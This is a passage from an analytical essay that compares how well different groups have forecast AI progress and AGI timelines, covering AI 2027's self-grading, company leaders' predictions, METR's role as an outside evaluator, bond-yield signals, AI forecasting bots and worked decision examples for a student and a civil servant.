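The team grades the scenario by how fast reality has moved compared with the story. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario appeared, and in the story the leading company reached $500 billion about two months later. OpenAI took six months, so on this measure reality moved at about a third of the predicted pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) combined many such comparisons in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and estimated the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. Revenue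 was slightly ahead of the story, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind it.

The team's grade depends on how it averages its results. Averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. For the length of coding tasks, actual progress was slightly ahead of the team's model but only two-thirds of the pace shown on its published graph. The two comparisons differ because the graph contained an error.

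In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%. The team had new data, but it had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, which had been one of the slowest. Some of the increase may therefore come from dropping those predictions. METR's November findings then put one measure, how much AI speeds up research, ahead of the story. The team had scored that measure as far behind for months.

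Some of AI 2027's political forecasts have been less accurate. In the scenario, China's government brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 and gives them priority for computing power, but Lifland and colleagues concede that this does not seem to have happened. They say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they blame the poll they chose to measure it. The team graded its own forecasts, but it has published the spreadsheet and reports its errors plainly. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. However, its boldest claims are about 2027, and its good record on 2025 revenue is limited evidence for them.

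### What company leaders said

Company leaders rarely enter tournaments, so their record has to come from interviews, essays and policy documents. The table lists some of their dated statements.

| Statement | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, 2025: AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed |
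| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Altman, October 2025: an "intern-level" AI researcher is "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Musk, 2025: superintelligence this year, or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Weeks left |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
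| Altman, 2025: AGI will "probably" arrive during Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |

Musk has the longest and worst record. Almost every year from 2015 to 2025, he said that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year. He has begun to postpone his forecasts for AI in general in the same way. In *2025 in AI predictions*, the blogger jessicata rated his claim about 2025 as mostly false, and by then he had already moved his forecast to 2026.

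People still disagree about what Amodei's forecast about code meant, even though it sounds precise. jessicata marked it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that lines of code are not what matters. A commenter replied that lines of code are a natural way to read the claim, but also thought Amodei was probably wrong. It is also unclear how much it would have mattered if he had been right. In late 2025 Anthropic's staff said Claude made them only 20–40% faster, although it was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

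Altman's claim about agents shows how much a forecast's grade depends on who grades it. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous tally of famous predictions, lists the claim as a miss. But Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a grade of fairly accurate to a similar claim in AI 2027, that coding agents would work more like employees in 2025.

Of Altman's forecasts, the one about an AI research intern has turned out best. In an October 2025 livestream, quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he said only that an intern-level assistant was "plausible" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached this goal. The post defined a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including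 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By the end of the month, OpenAI had dropped the hedge. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman told developers the company had predicted it would reach the goal within 12 months. An OpenAI colleague said its models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks without help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks about running models. A human intern who failed that often might still be useful. The forecast came true in a reasonable sense, but OpenAI itself chose the definition, ran the tests and announced the result.

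### Making "powerful AI" testable

Anthropic's forecast matters more than any of these. In March 2025 the company told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by early 2027. It did not say how anyone could tell whether the forecast had come true, or how likely it thought this was.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, infers from Amodei's description that powerful AI could do three things almost entirely without people: AI research, any remote scientific work at a typical laboratory or company, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. It counts the forecast as wrong if AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027. The post assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, in which case one miss would not prove much. The post itself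 gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

The post also works backwards to predict earlier milestones, so that readers don't have to wait until July to check its forecast. By June 2026, AI should usually be able to do jobs such as writing fast, reliable software to run a large model on an unfamiliar chip. By September, it should make research engineers about five times faster and complete most engineering tasks that would take a person months. By December, it should be able to do almost all research engineering alone.

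OpenAI's published figures are well short of this. A system that finishes a third of day-long tasks in September is not finishing most months-long ones, although OpenAI's tasks and models differ from Anthropic's. On the other hand, the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff claimed in informal polls would easily beat the September target, if the figure were reliable. The milestones are still useful because they let people who disagree about 2027 argue about something they can observe in 2026, although the best measurements are inside the company.

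The sceptical author also underestimated the pace of progress. In the post, the author expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, but METR reported that result in May.

### Todd's verdict

In October 2026, Todd compared the groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He judged that someone who expected leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have "done pretty well".

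The panels' results support the part about experts and superforecasters. So do the forecasts about mathematics from AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, which were off by decades. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was much closer when he said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called one such forecast by Schmidt "pure fantasy". But Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would manage more than four of a list of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025.

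Todd's claim that leaders were only slightly early is harder to accept. His rule stretches a six-month forecast by up to a factor of three, which is generous, and he does not publish a list of leaders' statements scored as he scores his own. jessicata scored individual statements and found that most public predictions about 2025 had overestimated progress. She warns that people who make bold claims about the next year tend to expect a lot from it. The two results are compatible because Todd mostly compares panels, in which everyone answered the same question, while she collects predictions that people volunteered.

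Vague statements also make leaders look better than they should. Altman once said superintelligence was "thousands of days" away, which could mean anything from about five to 25 years. In 2023 Amodei said that a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years off. In 2025 he gave the same estimate for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. His words fit both his critics' accusation that he moved the date and his defenders' reply that the second system is much more capable than the first.

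Readers also can't tell from the rule how to adjust a longer forecast. When leaders predicted something within six months, it took up to a year longer than they said. If their forecasts are always late by up to a year, the powerful AI that Anthropic predicts should arrive by early 2028. If the wait is always up to three times as long as they predict, it could take until 2031.

### Would another period give another winner?

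Todd's 18 months fell in a period when AI progress sped up. If progress had dropped back to its pre-2024 pace, his halfway guesses would have been too high, and he might have written about hype instead.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI only since about 2022, and perhaps only in some subjects. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger counts as missed. Alexander found that the dates predicted by researchers surveyed that year were too early as often as they were too late. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that progress had been faster than those researchers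 forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games.

Whether forecasters look too cautious or too optimistic depends as much on the measure as on the period. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 questions on which Metaculus users had competed for money. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. But the users had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, by an amount that could be chance. Prieto doubted that some of the measures were very informative about AI, since one tracked the power of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

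Todd's comparison relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, which both rise when models improve, so unexpected results in them are closer to one surprise than to several. Forecasts about GDP and employment did better. Most forecasters expected no large effect on either by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. One popular commentator forecast in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after another six months of improvement. A civil servant who ignored that forecast and followed the economists would have written a better budget, even if the same economists had predicted scores on the FrontierMath benchmark very badly.

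### Knowledge or a lean?

Leaders' forecasts may have been accurate because they had seen unreleased models. They may also have been predicting rapid progress all along, for the sake of investors or out of conviction, and turned out to be right when progress sped up.

Suppose a listener is evenly split between these explanations. A leader with good private information would call the pace of progress correctly 80% of the time, whereas a leader with a standing lean always says "fast". Progress then turns out to be fast, as the leader predicted. The probability that the leader had good information is now

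(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 44%.

A leader's correct forecast of fast progress is only weak evidence that their forecasts can be trusted, because a leader who always predicts fast progress will be right whenever progress is fast. A correct forecast of slow progress would have been much stronger evidence, since such a leader would never have made it.

There has been no slow period since 2022 in which to run that test. But some things still progressed more slowly than others, and a well-informed leader should have been able to tell which. Leaders do not seem to have done so. Their forecasts about self-driving cars, the share of code that AI would write and AI smarter than any human were too early, and none of the statements in the table turned out too cautious. Well-informed forecasters without a bias should err in both directions. The XPT's experts give another reason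 to suspect a bias, because even with no AI company to finance, they expected too much of hydrogen and had higher expectations of AI.

Insiders do sometimes know something that matters, though. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that the median volunteer who answered before the announcement had expected a score below 24% even at the end of 2025. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen the result would have known this was too low. That advantage ended with the announcement, after which the volunteers raised their forecasts sharply and the survey's overall median came within a point of the right answer.

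Company leaders have the best information of anyone about their revenue, yet their forecasts of it were too low. In 2025, Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027. According to Todd, it was earning around $65 billion a year by September 2026. Leaders may have been cautious because investors could check the figure, but the gap is so large that they probably also underestimated how fast their business would grow.

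Superforecasters may also be biased, towards expecting things to stay as they are. This helps their accuracy on most questions about war and politics, because most feared events do not happen in any given year. The XPT's no-change rule did well for the same reason. On AI, the bias made their forecasts much less accurate. Their poor results since 2022 are therefore weak evidence that they reason badly about AI, just as the leaders' good results are weak evidence that the leaders reason well.

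## How a non-specialist can use forecasts that are biased or incomplete

### Correcting for a known lean

If a group's past forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction, a reader can adjust its next forecast in the opposite direction. For example, Todd's rule for company leaders turns "six months" into six to 18 months. The reader only needs to know the size of the bias, so this method works whether the bias comes from money, selection or temperament.

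Correcting a forecast for its bias fails if the bias changes. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was moving at 65% of the story's pace, which would put this transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August the estimate was 70–90%. The story covers about 32 months, from its publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027. Those events would take 49 months at 65% of the story's pace, ending in May 2029, and 36 months at 90%, ending in April 2028. Six months of new data and revised scoring had therefore moved the corrected date by up to a year. By November the team had returned to 2027, the date in the original story.

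A correction can also fail when a reader applies it to another subject. Most panels have predicted benchmark scores that were too low, but they were right to expect little effect on employment so far. A reader who sped up all their forecasts by the same factor would have made the employment forecasts worse. It is safest to correct only forecasts of the same kind and time horizon as those that showed the bias, and to use a range, as Todd does.

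### Averaging across groups

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose that each of *n* forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*²:

[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] ÷ *n*² = σ²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

Adding people shrinks only the second term. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is

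σ²[0.6 + 0.4/100] = 0.604σ².

Averaging two independent forecasts would give an error variance of 0.5σ², lower than the 0.604σ² from the hundred forecasters. The hundred are therefore only as accurate as about 1.7 independent forecasters (1 ÷ 0.604). Even two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 do slightly better than the hundred, at 0.6σ². After hearing from one AI company engineer, a reader therefore learns more from an economist or a power engineer than from another 99 people at the same company. These correlations are only illustrative.

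The formula also leaves out any bias that the forecasters share, which averaging within a group cannot remove. Combining groups with opposite biases can cancel some of the error, but nobody can be sure that the biases are the same size.

Including every forecaster can make an average forecast worse. Metaculus compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 below. Readers can't pick the ten best AGI forecasters in the same way, because there are no results to rank them by.

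### Agreement between people with opposed interests

A reader who can't measure forecasters' biases can look for a claim that people with opposite biases both accept. In the earlier example, a listener gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving soon and moved to 22% after a frontier company's leader predicted it. Suppose the head of a company that AGI would put out of business now makes the same prediction. If that person would say so 40% of the time when AGI was coming soon and 5% of the time when it wasn't, the listener should move from 22% to about 69%, a far larger change than the first prediction produced.

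Agreement between two opponents is strong evidence only if their interests conflict on the claim itself. A chief executive who wants to build AGI and a campaigner who wants to ban it disagree about policy, but both get more attention if people think AGI is close, so their agreement about dates is much weaker evidence than it looks.

People with genuinely opposed interests tend to agree only on vague claims. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that even many sceptics now concede that AGI could arrive within 20 years, when today's students will be about 40. That is useful to a student who had dismissed the idea, but "could" can mean any probability from 5% to 50%.

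### Following public measurements

Readers can also extend a trend themselves instead of relying on forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament failed to beat a rule that extended trends. The data are public, and readers don't have to decide whose motives to trust.

For AI that writes software, forecasters usually extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. They count coding as automated when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, a milestone they call the "automated coder". To forecast it, they had to estimate how fast the horizon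 doubles and how long it must become. In April 2026 Kokotajlo changed both estimates because a new Claude model had impressed him. He cut his median doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one.

The table starts from a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success, which a model reached in April 2026. A year of work in the table is 2,000 hours.

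| Horizon needed for an automated coder | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | May 2029 | July 2030 |
| 3 years of work | December 2029 | April 2031 |

The dates are within two years of one another, a much smaller spread than in most surveys, but every cell is based on the assumption that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028, earlier than any of them, partly because his forecasting model includes AI speeding up AI research. By August the team was looking for alternatives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes "huge weaknesses" in the method, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does. The team came to prefer forecasting from the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the forecaster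 estimates how long that gain takes to double.

A single benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything, but the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and can replace old ones with harder ones. Its points have no everyday meaning, though, so a reader must still work out what AI with a given score could do. When Lifland and colleagues used the index to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, they had to estimate how much faster research becomes with each extra point. This is the most important step, and a reader who wanted to avoid relying on insiders ends up relying on them for it. The forecast was December 2027 if Lifland and colleagues trusted what AI company staff said about their own speed-up, and July 2027 if they assumed there had been no meaningful speed-up a year earlier.

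### Relying on an outside assessor

An assessor with inside access to an AI company can examine evidence that public trends leave out, without owning shares in the company. How much to trust the result depends on who pays the assessor, who can remove things from the report, and who chose the questions.

METR is funded mainly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access like an employee's. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially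 or operationally. METR does not fully meet that standard, because it does its daily work with free models from the companies it assesses.

METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material from the November assessment, and whether any finding depended significantly on that material. Readers at least know where they are taking METR's word. An assessor without that right could publish a report that seemed complete but wasn't. Companies can also influence a review without redacting anything. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic's comments on their October review led to small changes in wording and method, but not in the conclusions.

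Anthropic had more influence over the questions, because it invited METR and could turn down requests for information. A company that expects a bad answer on one subject can offer information on another instead, and every published finding may still be accurate.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors are backed by law, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in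 Anthropic, but can't show that anyone intended the money to reach METR.

These are strong objections to treating METR as a regulator, but a reader who only wants a better forecast needs less from it. An assessor that can't stop a company can still report how fast the company is progressing. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration, which an assessor captured by the company would have been more likely to leave out.

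People who assess dangerous AI for a living probably expect it sooner than most people do, and rules about funding don't remove that selection effect. METR's staff list includes Ajeya Cotra, Tom Cunningham and Ryan Greenblatt, who have all published influential views on how fast AI is advancing. A reader who counts them and METR as four independent sources is overcounting.

### Reading market prices

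Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might give a less biased forecast than interviews do. But AI companies' share prices are hard to interpret, because rapid growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them, and fear of extinction would lower share prices.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract lenders. The textbook version of the relationship is

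*r* = ρ + γ*g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is people's impatience (to which a yearly risk of extinction adds) and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. At 30% growth, the economists' threshold for transformative AI, it would be 31%.

In January 2023 Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. They also found that higher real rates were followed by higher growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada.

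Low rates are better at ruling out confidence than at ruling out a modest chance. Consider a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, and suppose investors think 30% growth might begin in year 20. With the figures above, the formula gives these yields:

| Investors' probability of 30% growth from year 20 | Real yield per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

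The bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays ordinary, so its price depends mostly on that possibility. A 10% chance of an economic transformation adds only about a third of a percentage point to the bond's yield, a change that ordinary news about inflation or government debt could easily hide.

Investors may also have no way to profit from correcting the price. A bet on transformative AI pays out when the investor is either too rich to need the money or dead. A commenter on the economists' companion post, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, argued that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Investors do pay for research on share prices, but interest rates mostly reflect how much millions of people choose to save.

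Even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In the main version of Maresca's model, transformative AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. If Maresca is right, rates could be low even when investors expect AGI soon.

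*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Under a simple model like the one above, the releases made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. Bond prices can't be used to tell those last two apart, because money would be equally useless in both. It would be strange if better AI had made investors expect less from AI, and other news could easily have moved yields around the same dates. I would use interest rates only to check the claim that "the market" is sure AGI is coming soon.

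### Asking an AI

AI forecasting systems are available at any hour and have no career interests that could bias their forecasts. Most combine a frontier company's model with software that searches the news and averages several answers. In Metaculus's head-to-head scores, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson found that the summer's gap of 0.26 was far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

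de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote in August that AI was now close to the best human forecasters, having judged a year earlier that it could not compete with them. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. On the other side, Warren Hatch's employer, Good Judgment, sells the predictions of human superforecasters. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that nobody has made AI systems and superforecasters answer the same questions at the same time. But Hatch also expects AI to do "incredibly well" where data are plentiful and conditions stable. That is the kind of concession from an opposed interest that deserves extra weight.

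Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that most questions resolved so far on ForecastBench, the main test of AI forecasting, are short-range and rich in data, and that the longer ones are still open. Questions about AGI are neither short-range nor rich in data. On questions that already had a market price, AI has added little. According to *The copier line*, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the price they were shown, and 442 did worse, so a reader could have matched them by copying the price.

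The companies that train the underlying models also have an interest in what those models predict about AGI, and a reader can't check whether training has shifted the predictions, deliberately or not. Even if it hasn't, the models have learned from the same public argument that human forecasters read, so five chatbots that agree on a date are far from five independent opinions. Chatbots are more useful for questions that will soon have an answer, such as whether METR's longest time horizon will pass 16 hours by next summer.

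### A ten-year choice with three forecasts

In December 2026, a student is deciding whether to begin long training in accountancy, which will be worthwhile only if firms still want human accountants in the mid-2030s. The student needs to know the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and has found three forecasts, but none gives it directly. The last column contains the student's rough estimates from the published figures.

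| Forecast | Published figure | Rough chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, for all white-collar work | 85% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 25% by 2039, if before 2100 | 16% |
| AI Impacts' researchers, 2023, both questions merged | 20% by 2048 | 10% |

The simple average is 37%. Correcting for each group's likely bias hardly changes it. If the student lowers the figure from Lifland's group to 70%, because that group attracts people who expect rapid progress, and raises the other two to 25% and 20%, because such panels have recently underestimated progress, the average is 38%. The weights matter more than these corrections. LEAP and AI Impacts both asked many academics, and counting them as one forecast raises the average of the original figures to 49%. Giving Lifland's group a weight of only a tenth instead lowers that average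 to 20%. A reasonable person could therefore arrive at anything from about 20% to 50%.

Next the student considers what each choice would be worth. Suppose the long training is worth 100 points without AGI and 20 with it, while a shorter, broader course is worth 80 and 60. If *p* is the chance of AGI, the two are equal when

100 − 80*p* = 80 − 20*p*,

which gives *p* = 1/3. That is in the middle of the range, so the forecasts don't settle the choice, and the student shouldn't pretend that 37% does.

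A first year that counted towards both courses would let the student wait before choosing. Suppose the student starts with a probability of one third, and a year of news will move it to either 10% or 60%. At 10% the long training is worth 92 points, and at 60% the short course is worth 68. The chances of these outcomes must be 53% and 47% to average one third, so waiting is worth 81 points on average, compared with 73 for committing now. Waiting is therefore better if the lost time and fees amount to less than about eight points. Lifland's group expects AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027, which the student can check during the wait. If no company has such a system when 2028 begins, that forecast deserves less weight, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development.

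A civil servant with the same three forecasts may have an easier decision. Suppose that preparing a support scheme for displaced office workers costs £20 million now and would save £400 million if AGI arrived within ten years. The scheme is worth preparing if the chance of AGI in that time is above 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. All three forecasts are above 5%, so the civil servant can go ahead without deciding which one is right.

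### Thirty per cent of the engineers

80,000 Hours defends acting without a consensus on AGI with an analogy to an aeroplane. If 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, it argues, you should act as if there is a serious risk of an explosion rather than do nothing because the experts disagree.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats disagreement among experts as a reason to assume that AGI is far away. But the comparison can justify excessive precautions if readers apply it to every alarming forecast. A passenger who stays behind loses a ticket and a day, so even a 1% risk would justify staying. Precautions against AGI range from the civil servant's £20 million to halting AI research worldwide. People who oppose a halt can make a similar comparison, in which a minority of experts warn that patients will die waiting for drugs that AI would have discovered.

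The share of experts who are worried about AGI is not the probability that they are right. Suppose 30% of engineers say a plane is unsafe. A passenger deciding whether to get off would want to know how often that many engineers object to planes that land safely. If 30% object to every flight, their objections don't help the passenger judge this one. For AGI, there are no earlier cases to use for this comparison.
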